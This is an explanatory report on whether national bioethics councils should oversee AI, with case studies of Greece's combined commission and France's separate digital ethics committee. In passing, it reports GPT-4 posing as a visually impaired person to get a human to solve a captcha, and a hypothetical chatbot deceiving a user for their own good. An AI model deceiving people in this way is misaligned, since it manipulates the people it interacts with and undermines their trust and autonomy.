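# Should national bioethics bodies take on oversight of artificial intelligence?

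## What is a national bioethics body, and what would overseeing AI involve?

A national bioethics body is a standing council or commission that advises a state, or its public, on ethical questions in medicine and the life sciences, such as embryo research, organ donation, genetic testing and assisted dying. Its members are mostly doctors, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, and their written advice is normally not binding. In recent years several of these bodies have begun to advise on artificial intelligence (AI) as well, some under their existing mandate and others after a government widened it. Other governments have created new institutions for AI alone. Whether bioethics bodies are well suited to overseeing AI depends partly on what they can do today and partly on what oversight means, since the term can cover anything from writing an essay on fairness to fining a company.

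### Why states set them up

Takagi and Inoue (2026), in *Activities of national bioethics committees during the COVID-19 pandemic*, quote the definition used by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. It describes a committee that "systematically and continually addresses the ethical dimensions of" the health sciences, the life sciences and innovative health policies. The word "continually" excludes a panel that a government convenes for one crisis and then dissolves, which is mostly what Canada has done. Lapteva, Bubela and colleagues (2024), in *From Patchwork to Framework*, interviewed eleven Canadian experts about this approach. Ten saw a need for an additional national body, and one thought the existing committees were sufficient.

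The first national bioethics body was created in response to a research scandal. In 1972 a whistleblower revealed that the US Public Health Service had spent forty years observing untreated syphilis in poor African American men in rural Alabama, in what is now called the Tuskegee study. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which set up the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. Capron (2017), in *Building the Next Bioethics Commission*, infers that legislators did not trust the health department to deal with the problem internally and wanted a public examination of research ethics well beyond the one study.

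Unease about new technology began before the scandal, though. *What's the Use?* (Dyck Brian and Cook-Deegan, 2017) describes hearings that Senator Walter Mondale held in the late 1960s, amid talk of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and rumours of human cloning. The heart surgeon Christiaan Barnard and the biochemist Arthur Kornberg told Congress that moralisers would use a commission to obstruct science. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, disagreed, saying that many decisions about biological technology were not merely technical and that the public had to deliberate on them. Mondale's efforts got no response from the House of Representatives, and a commission came only after Tuskegee. In 1980 three national religious organisations pressed the White House about the dangers of genetic engineering, and President Carter's science adviser handed the subject to a second commission,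 which reported in 1982.

Reproductive medicine prompted France to create a national bioethics body. President François Mitterrand established the Comité consultatif national d'éthique (CCNE) almost exactly a year after the first French IVF baby was born on 24 February 1982 (CCNE, 2023). It was the first permanent national bioethics body. The American commissions were all temporary, and the last of them held its final meeting in August 2016. In Britain, the Nuffield Foundation, a charity, founded the Nuffield Council on Bioethics in 1991 because of concern that the country had no national body for the ethics of biological and medical research, according to the Council's *35 Years Impact Report*.

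### Who sits on them, and what force their advice has

Appointment rules differ a good deal. Under the act that founded the German Ethics Council (2007), the Bundestag (the federal parliament) proposes half of the 26 members and the federal government the other half, and members of a legislature or government may not join. In France, ministers, research institutes, a senior judge and patients' associations each nominate candidates, while the President of the Republic picks members from the country's main philosophical and spiritual traditions (CCNE, 2025). Representatives of patients' and family associations first took seats in April 2022, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Des représentants associatifs intègrent le Comité consultatif national d'éthique*. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) advertises its vacancies and chooses its own members, which it can do because it is not a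 state body. The Nuffield Foundation, the charity Wellcome and the publicly funded Medical Research Council jointly pay for it.

Such a body mainly produces opinions (*avis* in French, *Stellungnahmen* in German), which are formal documents that analyse a question and usually end in recommendations. A minister or parliament may refer the question, or the members may choose it themselves (own-initiative work). About two thirds of the more than 150 opinions and reports that the CCNE issued in its first forty years were responses to referrals from the authorities. CCNE members vote on each opinion in plenary and may attach a minority view. Members of the German body may also include their dissent in the text.

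A government does not have to act on a bioethics body's opinion. German law has the council send its opinions to the Bundestag and the government "for their information", but does not require them to answer. Capron calls persuasion a commission's "only true power". The one American attempt to add to that power came with the President's Commission, which sat from 1980 to 1983 and whose reports Capron worked on. It could address a recommendation to any federal agency. The agency then had sixty days to publish it for comment and another 180 days to adopt it or explain in print why it would not. Capron thinks this power was weaker than it looked, because only Congress could do anything about an agency that ignored the deadline, and after the commission closed no one was left to press agencies to respond.

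### What the WHO survey found

The number of these bodies is uncertain. Hummel, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Taking stock of the availability and functions of National Ethics Committees worldwide*, searched committee websites, drew on their own contacts, and counted 124 national ethics committees in 100 countries. Lapteva and colleagues write of more than 140 countries, which looks high and may be a count of committees. Hummel and colleagues class 50 of the 124 as bioethics bodies in the sense used here. Another 41 mainly review individual research projects, 12 write policy for research, 16 combine functions, and the remaining five could not be classified from their websites.

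The best evidence on how the bodies work comes from *A survey of national ethics and bioethics committees* (Köhler, Reis and Saxena, 2020), which the World Health Organization (WHO) hosted on its survey system. The researchers emailed a questionnaire in English to representatives of 146 committees between 30 January and 21 February 2018. Representatives of 87 committees (59.6%) replied. They came from 84 countries, 27 of them high-income, and covered every World Bank income group.

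Of the 87 committees, 46 rested on a legal act and 41 on a government decision. Köhler and colleagues think that a legal basis makes a committee more likely to last, since it implies at least some public support. More than half of the committees were affiliated with a health ministry. The median committee had 15 members and met eight times a year. Medicine was represented on 85 committees, and 72 had a philosopher or ethicist. People in the field disagree about how important it is to have ethicists as members. Capron would leave the expertise to staff, consultants and witnesses, and fill the committee with a varied group of thoughtful people who can reach conclusions that the public understands. Köhler and colleagues want at least one bioethicist as a member, to challenge the arguments. AI raises much the same choice, since a council can recruit computer scientists as members or only call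 them as witnesses.

The staffing figures are the bleakest. Most committees had a secretariat, but the median secretariat had the equivalent of two full-time employees and its committee wanted four. Only 12 of the 77 committees that answered this question had as many staff as they said they needed. The stated needs are probably a little inflated, since few organisations will tell a surveyor that they have enough people, but two employees is still a small number.

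Governments supplied a median of 90% of the committees' funding. Only 30 of 74 committees had more than one source, and just one mentioned industry. Dependence on government is therefore a bigger problem for these bodies than dependence on companies. Governments appointed the members of 61 committees and the chair of 41, and directly supervised 15. Only 35 of the 87 representatives expressed no concerns about independence. Köhler and colleagues note that closeness to government brings access to information and a higher profile, so they do not conclude that committees should keep away from it. They describe a fine line between closeness and dependence, but do not say exactly where to draw it.

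The median committee issued only two reports, opinions or recommendations a year, and 21 of the 87 made no ethics recommendation to their government in 2017. Seventy-seven took expert technical advice, but only 29 held public consultations, and 31 neither issued a press release nor worked with broadcasters.

These figures are almost nine years old, and the committees reported them themselves. The 59 committees that never replied are probably not the busiest, so the true picture in 2018 may have been worse. But the sample includes some bodies that do little beyond reviewing research, and many from poor countries, so the medians understate what the best-equipped councils can do. The Nuffield Council, for instance, has a staff of around 15. Even well-funded bodies gave digital questions little attention until recently. Hummel and colleagues sorted 486 documents from 2009 to 2019 by main subject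 and found 14 on digital health, compared with 59 on research ethics and 25 on organ transplantation.

### Five tasks of oversight

AI is a loose term, and what there is to oversee depends on the system. A program that looks for tumours in X-ray images has one purpose and a known set of users. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model that qualifies this year may not next year. These models can write software, analyse documents, answer medical questions and do many other things that their developers did not specifically plan. Even the developers have to test a model to find out what it can do, whether helpful or dangerous.

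Oversight of AI, frontier or not, divides into five tasks: advising on values, organising public deliberation, drafting rules, testing systems, and enforcing rules.

Ethics councils traditionally advise on values. For AI, this means setting out what is at stake in a particular use, which interests conflict, and which should give way. In March 2024, for example, Greece's national commission presented its views on AI in health care. *The Official Presentation of the National Bioethics Commission* (2024), from the European Public Law Organization, which hosted the event, describes the commission's document as the first official Greek one to treat the subject comprehensively. This kind of work requires judgement and a varied membership, but not access to computer code.

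Public deliberation means organised discussion in which citizens, not only experts, weigh a question and report their views. France has gone furthest in writing this into law. Since 2011 the CCNE has had to hold Estates General, a nationwide round of public debate, before parliament changes the bioethics law, and since 2021 it has also had to run yearly debates with regional ethics centres. These debates could also address questions about AI, such as whether a hospital may let software decide which patients a doctor sees first. Not every council has experience with this kind of work, since only 29 of 87 committees hold public consultations.

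Helping to draft laws brings a body closer to power. Greece's National Commission for Bioethics and Technoethics sends members to the committees that draft laws in its field, which includes AI. Experts can also influence a law less directly. *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics* records that the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose ethical guidance had no legal force, and that recital 27 of the EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, now refers to the group's work. A recital explains a law but does not itself bind anyone, so this influence is real but limited.

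Testing AI models is engineering work. AI security institutes, which are state bodies with technical staff, run experiments on advanced models to look for dangerous abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests how well a model can break into computer networks. This work requires specialists, a lot of computing power, and access to the models, preferably before their release, so a secretariat of two cannot do it.

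Finally, enforcement needs legal powers over companies. For most AI systems, the EU AI Act gives these powers to market surveillance authorities, national authorities that can demand information and impose penalties. For general-purpose models, which include frontier AI, the European Commission alone enforces the Act's obligations on providers, through its AI Office. Older regulators are also moving into AI. At a hearing in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the head of the data protection authority CNIL listed regulating AI among the challenges facing her institution. Dedicated AI bodies are institutions that states create, or give new powers, specifically to advise on, test or regulate AI. They do most of the testing and enforcing.

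On paper, bioethics bodies cover the first two tasks on this list and part of the third. Article 19 of UNESCO's 2005 declaration on bioethics, which urged countries to set up ethics committees, has them assess scientific and technological developments, make recommendations, contribute to guidelines and foster public debate. The article also has committees assess research projects involving human beings, which is closer to testing and enforcement because a review committee can usually stop a study from starting. But the committee reviews a plan and does not test a finished product, and Köhler and colleagues note that national ethics committees do not usually review individual projects anyway.

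The tasks also depend on one another. Testers can establish that a model gives useful help to a burglar or a hacker, but not how much of such help a society should tolerate in exchange for the model's benefits. An ethics council can consider that trade-off, but without the testers it would be guessing at the size of the risk. If the five tasks are split among different organizations, those organizations need a way to communicate.

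### Four arrangements

In 2021 Greece created a single commission for both bioethics and "technoethics", the ethics of technology in general. Its mandate expressly includes AI, algorithms and robotics. France has two committees, and the older one, the CCNE, gives administrative support to the newer one, which covers digital technology, and writes joint opinions with it on subjects they share (CCNE 2024). Germany has left its council unchanged, and the council takes up AI under a 2007 mandate that covers research and development "in particular in the field of the life sciences" and so is not limited to that field. In Britain, the Nuffield Council works on biomedicine and health, while the AI Security Institute and other public institutions deal with AI.

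## What happened when Greece gave one commission both bioethics and technology?

Greece created its National Bioethics Commission by a law of December 1998, and in February 2021 parliament replaced it with the National Commission for Bioethics and Technoethics. The new commission kept the old one's staff and purely advisory role. The main change was that it covered more subjects, so Greece is a good case for studying the effect of a wider mandate alone.

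### A wider mandate on a small base

Under Article 30 of the 2021 Greek law, the commission advises the state on the life sciences and on "new technologies in general", including AI. Tsekeris and Vagena (2021), its first vice-chair and chair, wrote in *The Institution of the National Bioethics & Technoethics Committee and the New Challenges* that the new body filled a significant gap, in Greece and in Europe, in dealing with the pace of technology and its growing part in daily life. They had just taken up their posts, so a favorable view was to be expected.

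The 2021 law mattered for technology unrelated to biology, but it made little difference in medicine. The National Commission for Bioethics and Technoethics' anniversary catalogue, *Opinions and Recommendations*, lists the old commission's opinions on electronic health records (2015) and big data in health (2017), and its recommendation on tracing Covid-19 contacts (2020). The old commission could probably have written about AI in hospitals without the new law.

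The law provides for eleven "scientists of high repute", balanced as evenly as possible between the sciences and the humanities. The Prime Minister appoints all of them for four years, renewable once, and parliament gives an opinion only on the chair. In March 2022 the Prime Minister added two members, bringing the total to thirteen. The commission answers to the Prime Minister and draws its budget from the Presidency of the Government, the administration that supports him. It must meet at least every two months and send a report to the Prime Minister, the Speaker and the party leaders by the end of each February. Two parliamentary committees then debate the report in a joint session.

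The same law rebuilt another advisory body, the National Commission for Human Rights, on better terms. Public services must help the human rights commission, which can carry out on-site investigations. Every year, ministries must report on human rights in their field and say which of the commission's recommendations they have adopted. The legislators chose not to impose a similar duty for the ethics commission. It may ask public services, companies and individuals for information, but its part of the law sets no penalty for refusing and doesn't require ministries to respond to its opinions. The human rights commission also got fifteen staff posts, while the ethics commission got seven: three scientific officers on four-year contracts, a secretary and three support staff. Seven is well above the median of two in the WHO survey, but these seven have to cover AI and robotics as well as all of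 bioethics.

The government was also slow to fill the commission's top post. Effy Vayena (the Vagena of the 2021 paper), a bioethicist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich, chaired it from April 2021 to December 2023. The vice-chair Charalambos Tsekeris, who works on digital sociology, then served as interim chair for 29 months. The first members' four-year terms ran out in April 2025, but they stayed on for another year because the law extends terms until new members take over. In April 2026 a parliamentary committee endorsed Tsekeris as permanent chair, and on 15 May the Minister of State named the thirteen current members, according to the National Commission for Bioethics and Technoethics. An interim chair can sign opinions too, and the commission kept working. But the EU AI Act came into force and Greece drew up its AI strategy during these years, and a government that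 saw the commission as central to AI policy would presumably have found it a permanent chair sooner.

### Where the AI knowledge came from

The commission brought in most of its AI expertise from outside. The 2021 law lets it set up working groups of civil servants or private experts, and the old commission had set up a similar group on Covid-19 in March 2020. In May 2023 the new commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI to help it write recommendations on AI and on digital transformation generally. The National Commission for Bioethics and Technoethics' *Appointment of High-Level Expert Group of Artificial Intelligence* lists fifteen members from May 2023 and five more from February 2024.

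Four of the original fifteen members came from Demokritos, a national research centre, where they worked on subjects such as AI in health care, AI ethics and AI law. Most of the others were pharmacologists, lawyers and philosophers, but the group also had a psychiatrist, a professor of decision sciences from the business school INSEAD, and the president of the Greek Patients' Association. The 2024 additions included Ioannis Pitas, a professor of informatics in Thessaloniki, and Timos Sellis, who directs the Archimedes research unit. This is a sensible group for deciding what a hospital should ask before it buys a diagnostic program, but it is much less suited to judging frontier AI, since none of the twenty listed a post at a company that trains such models or experience of testing them for dangerous abilities.

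An expert group costs little and is flexible, since the commission can add people when a new subject comes up. The 2024 recruits included a specialist in distance education, and about a year later the commission published an opinion on AI in schools. The group's weakness is that its experts contribute but only the commission's thirteen members vote.

The commission's membership has since become less technical. When the previous commission left office in 2026, it lost an emeritus professor of machine learning, the deputy director of an institute for information technology, and the head of a company that uses AI to develop drugs. The six newcomers are two doctors and four lawyers. One of the lawyers, the new vice-chair Lilian Mitrou, teaches in an engineering department and came from the expert group, so the group has at least served as a route into the commission. The president of Demokritos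 stayed on. But the law requires balance only between the sciences and the humanities, and a medical professor counts as a scientist just as much as a computer scientist does, so the commission could gradually turn back into a bioethics commission without breaking the law.

### Three opinions on AI

The commission presented its first AI opinion, on health care, in March 2024, though the document is dated December 2023. Before writing it, the commission held repeated hearings with scientists and representatives of the groups concerned.

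The opinion, as summarised in the National Commission for Bioethics and Technoethics' *Opinions and Reports*, starts from the fact that Greek researchers are developing AI applications and that more and more of these are becoming established in clinical practice. It then maps the ethical problems and approaches them through two sets of principles, one ethical and one "operational-procedural", meaning rules for how institutions should use the systems. It ends with proposals for the "harmonious integration" of AI into Greek health care. The commission therefore largely took it for granted that hospitals would use AI and advised on the conditions. That is a reasonable way to advise a health ministry, but it leaves less room for the harder question of whether some uses should not happen at all.

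The joint opinion with the Cyprus National Bioethics Committee, *Ethics of Predictive Analytics in Health*, followed in 2024. The Greek commission dates it to 31 October and the Cypriot committee to 5 November. Predictive analytics uses data about past patients to estimate what will happen to a current one, such as the chance that she will develop a disease or return to hospital. British hospitals have piloted it to predict who is likely to miss an appointment, according to the British entry in the Council of Europe's *Developments in the field of bioethics in member states and other states* (2025).

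Bioethicists had already faced similar questions with genetic tests, which can also tell a healthy person about an illness that may never come. These tests raise questions about whether she wants to know, who else may know, and what an insurer may do with the answer. The old Greek commission issued an opinion on genetic data in private insurance in 2008, and the Cypriot committee took up medical prognosis and insurance in April 2025, six months after the joint opinion. But a genetic test usually points to an identifiable gene, while a statistical model may combine hundreds of items from a patient's record in a way her doctor cannot explain.

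The third opinion, from March 2025, concerns AI in Greek schools and is the only one of the three that goes beyond health. It also shows the effect of the 2021 law most clearly, since a commission confined to the life sciences would have had trouble justifying an opinion on classroom software.

Three opinions is not many, but the commission publishes little on any subject. Its catalogue, which runs to 2025, lists 53 texts from the old commission in 21 years and nine from the new one since 2021, a drop from about two and a half a year to about two. The new commission's other six texts deal with Covid-19, biobanks (stores of human tissue for research) and the ethical review of research. Going by their titles, none of the nine deals with AI in policing, hiring or border control, or with general-purpose models. So the wider mandate took some of the commission's time away from bioethics without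 adding capacity.

Some of the members' thinking on AI has appeared outside the commission. In July 2026 the think tank diaNEOsis published Μήτρου, Ασσαέλ and colleagues (2026), *[Πώς] μπορεί η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη να είναι ηθική και σύννομη;* ("[How] can AI be ethical and lawful?"), a study coordinated by Mitrou with contributions from Tsekeris and another member, the philosopher Stavroula Tsinorema. Its subject is central to technoethics, but the study is not a commission opinion.

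### Who received the powers

Member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the EU AI Act. Greece and most others missed the deadline, but Carassava, in *Greek Parliament Passes AI Regulation Law*, counts Greece among the first countries to complete the task. The government held a consultation on a draft bill from 21 June to 6 July 2026, and parliament passed the bill as Law 5321/2026 on 16 July. The ethics commission has the right to comment on bills in its field before they reach parliament, but the new commission was two months into its term and required to meet only every two months, so it had little time to comment on this one.

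The Hellenic Data Protection Authority received the largest role. It oversees the rules on banned AI practices, the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists (hiring and policing, for example), and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI or a deepfake. According to its own account of the law, it also receives complaints from the public and acts as Greece's contact point for the EU. The telecommunications regulator, EETT, approves the organisations that certify high-risk systems and houses a centre of technical expertise for the other authorities. The two regulators together run a "sandbox" in which companies can try out systems under supervision.

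The authorities that supervise products already regulated by EU law, such as medical devices, also oversee high-risk AI inside those products. So even in health, where the ethics commission has done most of its AI work, enforcement went to other bodies.

Under the text the Hellenic Parliament passed, the authorities can issue warnings and orders, impose the AI Act's fines, and add periodic penalties of up to 2% of a company's average daily worldwide turnover until it complies. They can also penalise public bodies, and they must publish each sanction with the offender's name. Public bodies must record every AI system they use, with its purpose, data and risks to people's rights, in a central register kept by the digital ministry. According to PwC's *New national framework for the implementation of the AI Act in Greece* (2026), systems already in use must be registered by 31 December 2026.

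None of the 26 articles that apply the AI Act mentions the ethics commission, although an earlier Greek law on AI, Law 4961/2022, gave it a consultative role. Its absence is most striking in a minor provision on codes of conduct, which are voluntary commitments under Article 95 of the AI Act on matters such as the EU's ethical guidelines for trustworthy AI and the effects on vulnerable people. The provision makes the telecommunications regulator's centre responsible for facilitating the codes, even though drafting ethical guidance is an ethics commission's job.

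The commission is also missing from the government's November 2024 list of bodies that protect fundamental rights and may demand the documents that organisations keep under the AI Act. According to DataGuidance, a regulatory news service, the list has four bodies: the data protection authority, the Ombudsman, the communications privacy authority and the National Commission for Human Rights. The same 2021 law gave the human rights commission and the ethics commission their present form, but of the two, only the human rights commission may now demand those documents.

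There are good reasons not to make the ethics commission an enforcer. It has only three scientific officers, and it is badly placed to fine the Prime Minister's ministries because it is funded from his budget. The data protection authority is also short of staff, and for two years it will fill its new posts by transferring civil servants from other services, but it has long experience of investigating and penalising organisations. The law does not give the commission even an advisory seat, which is harder to explain.

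The commission still has a few indirect ways to contribute to AI oversight. The data protection authority can call on public bodies for help, and the law's list of those bodies is open-ended. The telecommunications regulator's centre may consult outside experts. The commission could also use its right to request information to examine the new register and see which AI systems Greek hospitals, schools and ministries use. That would be a better basis for future opinions than hearings alone.

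The commission does not set AI strategy either. The Prime Minister has a separate High-Level Advisory Committee on AI, which wrote *A Blueprint for Greece's AI Transformation* in November 2024. The legal guide Legal 500 describes the blueprint as the country's main strategic roadmap, covering innovation, education, regulation and the use of AI in government. The digital ministry has also had a Special Secretariat for AI and Data Governance since January 2026. Tsekeris linked the ethics commission and the strategy committee by sitting on both while he was interim chair, according to the Delphi Economic Forum's *Charalambos Tsekeris* page. Having one person on both bodies is useful in a small country, but the link ends when that person leaves.

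### Cyprus: similar subjects without the new name

The Cyprus National Bioethics Committee does not have "technology" in its name, but in 2025 it issued opinions on the use of AI (24 May) and on the impact of AI on political thought (21 October). The second is further from medicine than anything the Greek commission has published on AI. Similarly, Austria's Bioethics Commission addressed platform work and AI-based work in June 2024 through their effects on workers' health. These are only two cases, but they suggest that what a council writes about depends at least as much on its members' interests as on its name.

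In May 2025 the Cypriot committee made more conventional proposals to its government. Drawing on World Health Organization guidelines and European Parliament reports, it called for a national strategy on AI in health care, broad participation by experts and institutions, and education for citizens and scientists. The Cyprus Mail reported that the committee also urged the government to create a separate council of scientific experts, which would write guidelines and plan for the production of "advanced and reliable AI". The Greek commission had instead appointed its own experts two years earlier.

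## Why did France set up a second ethics committee for digital technology?

France left its bioethics council, the CCNE, as it was and created a separate committee for digital technology. The CCNE deals with ethical problems in biology, medicine and health, and with the effects that progress in any other field has on health. That covers a program that reads X-rays but not a chatbot that writes school essays, unless health is defined very broadly. Greece addressed the same gap in 2021 by widening the mandate of one commission. The French government had already started its separate committee by then, but the permanent committee did not have all its members until more than six years after the Prime Minister's first request.

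### A pilot that outlasted its schedule

In a 2018 report on AI for the government, Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, proposed an ethics committee for digital technology modelled on the CCNE. The CCNE offered in its Opinion 129 to help set the committee up rather than treating it as a competitor (Kirchner 2020, *The French National Committee for Digital Ethics*). In July 2019 the Prime Minister asked the CCNE's president to launch a pilot and told it to start with chatbots, self-driving cars, and AI in medical diagnosis.

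The pilot committee, the Comité national pilote d'éthique du numérique (CNPEN), began in December 2019 with 27 members, including computer scientists, philosophers, doctors and lawyers. Five members also sat on the CCNE, according to the CNPEN. The committee shared the CCNE's premises and worked in much the same way, so it could choose its own subjects and bring outside experts into its working groups. Its director, the computer scientist Claude Kirchner, had been a member of the CCNE since 2017.

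Kirchner gave a philosophical and a practical reason for having such a committee. The philosophical reason is that information has become as important as matter, energy or life, so people should ask which values its machines carry. The practical reason is that digital products reach millions of users very quickly, and the law can end up having to follow the standards that companies set in practice. The practical reason seems stronger, although the French state did not act as quickly as it would require.

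Kirchner expected the pilot to recommend a permanent body in early 2021, but the government did not create one until its decree of 23 May 2024. In the meantime the CNPEN issued nine opinions, about two a year, the same as the median committee in the WHO survey. The opinions covered the Prime Minister's three subjects as well as digital tools for leaving the Covid-19 lockdown, health data platforms, facial recognition, generative AI, the metaverse, and what to do with old scientific papers when an author changes name.

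The permanent body is the Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique (CCNEN). Its founding press release, CCNEN's *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique* (2024), describes France as the first nation with a national committee of this kind, which is true only if one leaves out Greece, where technology is half of a commission's work. President Emmanuel Macron named Kirchner as the French committee's president in February 2025, nine months after the decree, and the Prime Minister appointed the twenty members on 4 September 2025. France had three prime ministers in the fifteen months between the decree and the members' appointment, which probably explains much of the delay. The first parts of the EU AI Act took effect in the same period, when the committee had no members and could not advise anyone on them.

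### What the two committees share and what separates them

The CCNE manages the CCNEN's finances and administration, and the two have the same press contact. The sociologist Emmanuel Didier sits on both. *Autorités administratives indépendantes et libertés. Actualités de l'année 2024* (Debaets, Palma-Amalric and colleagues) presents the split into two committees as a way to strengthen expertise, and reports that their presidents can jointly convene them as a single college if a subject concerns both. Like the CCNE, the CCNEN may choose its own subjects and can only advise.

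The two committees have different legal bases. The Prime Minister appointed CCNE members on a report from the health minister and under the public health code (Premier ministre, *Décret du 14 mai 2025*, 2025). For the CCNEN, Premier ministre's *Décret du 4 septembre 2025* (2025) instead cites a report from the economy minister and the decree of 2024. A government can change a decree without a vote in parliament, so the newer committee is easier to alter or abolish. Köhler and colleagues would expect it to be less durable.

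The economy ministry also has an interest in the growth of French AI companies, and the CCNEN's early announcements have a commercial tone that would sound odd from a bioethics council. CCNEN's *Le Président de la République nomme Claude Kirchner* (2025) presents ethics as a strategic tool that makes it easier to combine innovation and competitiveness. This has not obviously softened the committee's advice, since its first opinion recommends several outright bans.

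The members listed in CCNEN's *Le Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique annonce la nomination* (2025) show that a separate committee gains technical expertise. At least five of the twenty work in computing, AI or medical informatics, including Francis Bach of Inria, the national research institute for digital science, and the roboticist Raja Chatila. Ministers proposed only seven members, and universities, research institutes, academies, the two highest courts, the data protection authority and similar bodies proposed the rest. Six members had already served on the pilot. But the CCNEN is more of a specialist committee than the CCNE, and unlike the CCNE it has no seats for religious and philosophical traditions. A magistrate and the public affairs director of a health insurer hold its two civil society seats.

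### Chatbots before ChatGPT

The CNPEN adopted its opinion on chatbots on 15 September 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most chatbots then followed strategies their developers had written in advance, but the committee expected newer language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA to change the field. CNPEN's *Ethical issues of conversational agents* (2021) concentrates on language. A chatbot can produce fluent sentences without any experience behind them, and it cannot take responsibility for what it tells people. Users still attribute thoughts, feelings and sometimes moral responsibility to it. The CNPEN concluded that a warning is not enough, because some users become emotionally involved even when they know they are talking to a machine.

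The opinion contains thirteen recommendations, ten design principles and eleven research questions. The CNPEN wanted operators to tell people clearly when they are talking to a machine, and manufacturers to limit how much personality they give a chatbot. Default names, pronouns and voices should avoid gender bias. The CNPEN also recommended that a chatbot neither return a user's insults nor report the user to an authority.

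The disclosure rule had precedents, though none in French law. California had required disclosure since July 2019 from chatbots that sell products or try to win votes, and the European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 included a broader version. The committee was original in treating emotional attachment and "deadbots", which imitate the way a dead person spoke or wrote, as public questions. It admitted that scientific studies on these subjects were scarce.

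Some of the opinion's reasoning would be familiar to a medical ethicist. In one example, a user who has not exercised enough asks a chatbot to order a fast-food meal. The chatbot could pretend that the restaurant has run out, or refuse and explain the medical advice. Doctors have long argued about whether they may deceive patients for their own good. The CNPEN held that manipulation remains morally problematic however useful it is, and that deception infringes the user's autonomy unless the chatbot discloses it.

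The committee also consulted the public. *Conversational agents*, an English summary of the opinion, reports 96 contributions between July 2020 and January 2021. Contributors were sharply divided: some saw nothing wrong with insulting a computer program, for instance, while others thought that it degrades the person who does it. Ninety-six volunteers cannot show what the French think, but the committee used arguments they supplied.

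### Generative AI, in four months

On 20 February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT appeared, the minister for digital affairs asked the CNPEN for an opinion on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or computer code. The committee adopted its opinion, *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle générative* (2023), on 30 June. That was fast for an ethics council, and well timed, because the EU institutions were about to negotiate the final text of the AI Act.

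Ten of the 22 recommendations concern design and research, and twelve concern governance. In the most technical proposal, the CNPEN wanted the law to require a watermark in text written by language models, so that a teacher could check an essay and an injured party could trace a text to its source. A language model chooses each small piece of text from several likely candidates, and a watermark adds a regular pattern to those choices that software can detect. The watermark has to survive attempts to erase it, and the software has to recognise it without knowing which model wrote the text. The CNPEN called balancing these two requirements an open research problem.

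Another recommendation is closer to safety testing. Before releasing a foundation model (a large general model on which other products are built), developers should study its unexpected behaviour, possibly with an independent "red team" that attacks the model to expose its faults, and publish the results with the model. No EU law required this at the time.

The CNPEN also wanted the AI Act to classify foundation models on the market, and all generative systems, as high-risk, the category with the heaviest obligations short of a ban. Models released free under a non-commercial licence would not count as being on the market, but would still have to meet transparency and evaluation requirements. EU legislators instead gave general-purpose models a separate set of rules. The committee proposed that France create a national centre for research and training on AI ethics, and a "control agency",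 whose powers it did not describe.

The opinion also drew on bioethics. When discussing whether developers should release their models openly, the CNPEN compared the problem to dual-use research in biology, where work that helps medicine may also help someone cause harm. It thought that several recommendations of France's biosecurity council also applied to AI, and it therefore considered open release acceptable if developers understand the risk of misuse and meet explicit criteria.

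The opinion has two weaknesses. Its annex lists only seven witnesses: two from Google, the head of Hugging Face (a company that hosts open models), and four people from government or the national computing infrastructure. None was a teacher, although the committee recommended that schools wait for studies of the effects on learning. The members also wrote that companies talk about human-level AI, which they called an unattainable horizon, to avoid concrete issues. That view looks less plausible now, and a committee that thinks very capable AI is unattainable has little reason to ask who should prepare for it. To its credit, the committee did mention an early warning sign in the discussion that leads to its recommendation on testing. GPT-4 had posed as a visually impaired person to persuade a human to solve a captcha, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out.

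### Brain-machine interfaces: a question for both committees

CCNE and CCNEN's *Interfaces cerveau-machine et autres neurotechnologies numériques* (2026) is the first opinion to carry the CCNEN's name and the third that the bioethics committee has written with its digital counterpart. The earlier two, on AI in medical diagnosis and on health data platforms, date from the pilot and appear in CCNE's *Rapport d'activité*. The CCNEN adopted the 2026 opinion on 12 February and the CCNE adopted it a week later. A brain-machine interface records brain activity and uses it to control a machine, which can, for example, let a paralysed person move a prosthesis or produce speech.

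The two lead authors were Jean-Antoine Girault, a neurologist, for the CCNE, and Catherine Tessier, a research director at the aerospace research agency ONERA, for the CCNEN. Both committees signed the whole text, so their separate contributions can only be inferred from its contents. On the medical side, the committees recommend that doctors use the devices only for needs validated by the national health authority, that research ethics committees approve all studies on people, and that there be a procedure for patients whose implant manufacturer goes out of business. On the digital side, they want the law to treat all neural data as sensitive personal data, and prefer processing the data on the device to sending it elsewhere. They also ask for regular checks of error rates, an emergency escape where a wrong response could be dangerous, and security analysis from the first prototype.

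Consent shows best why medical and digital ethics belong together. Medical ethics requires that a patient understand what she agrees to. But engineers usually use machine learning to link brain signals to a prosthesis, without really understanding how the neural circuits work, so nobody can give her a complete explanation. A doctor who knew nothing about machine learning might miss this problem, and an engineer might not see why it matters so much.

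The committees recommended their strictest limits for uses outside medicine. They proposed banning invasive devices without a validated medical purpose, and all digital neurotechnology for children and adolescents outside medicine and research. They would also forbid brain-controlled gambling and purchases, and the use of neural data for advertising or recommendation algorithms. They would treat it as discrimination for an employer to use neural data to hire, promote or dismiss someone.

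This does not prove that a country needs two committees. The German Ethics Council and the Nuffield Council are single bodies, and the opinion mentions that both are also working on neurotechnology. Work on the French text began under the pilot, so it took at least 21 months, including the 15 when the CCNEN had no members. A single council with several engineers might have finished sooner. But France's separate committee guarantees that engineers are included, which the Greek law does not.

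### A crowded field

On 20 February 2026, the day after the CCNE adopted that opinion, Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI and digital affairs, asked for a commission on generative AI and vulnerable users, particularly minors. The subject was very close to the pilot's work on chatbots, but she gave the task to the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique (CIANum), the Council for AI and Digital Affairs, rather than to either ethics committee. CIANum is an advisory body meant to inform public debate about digital technology.

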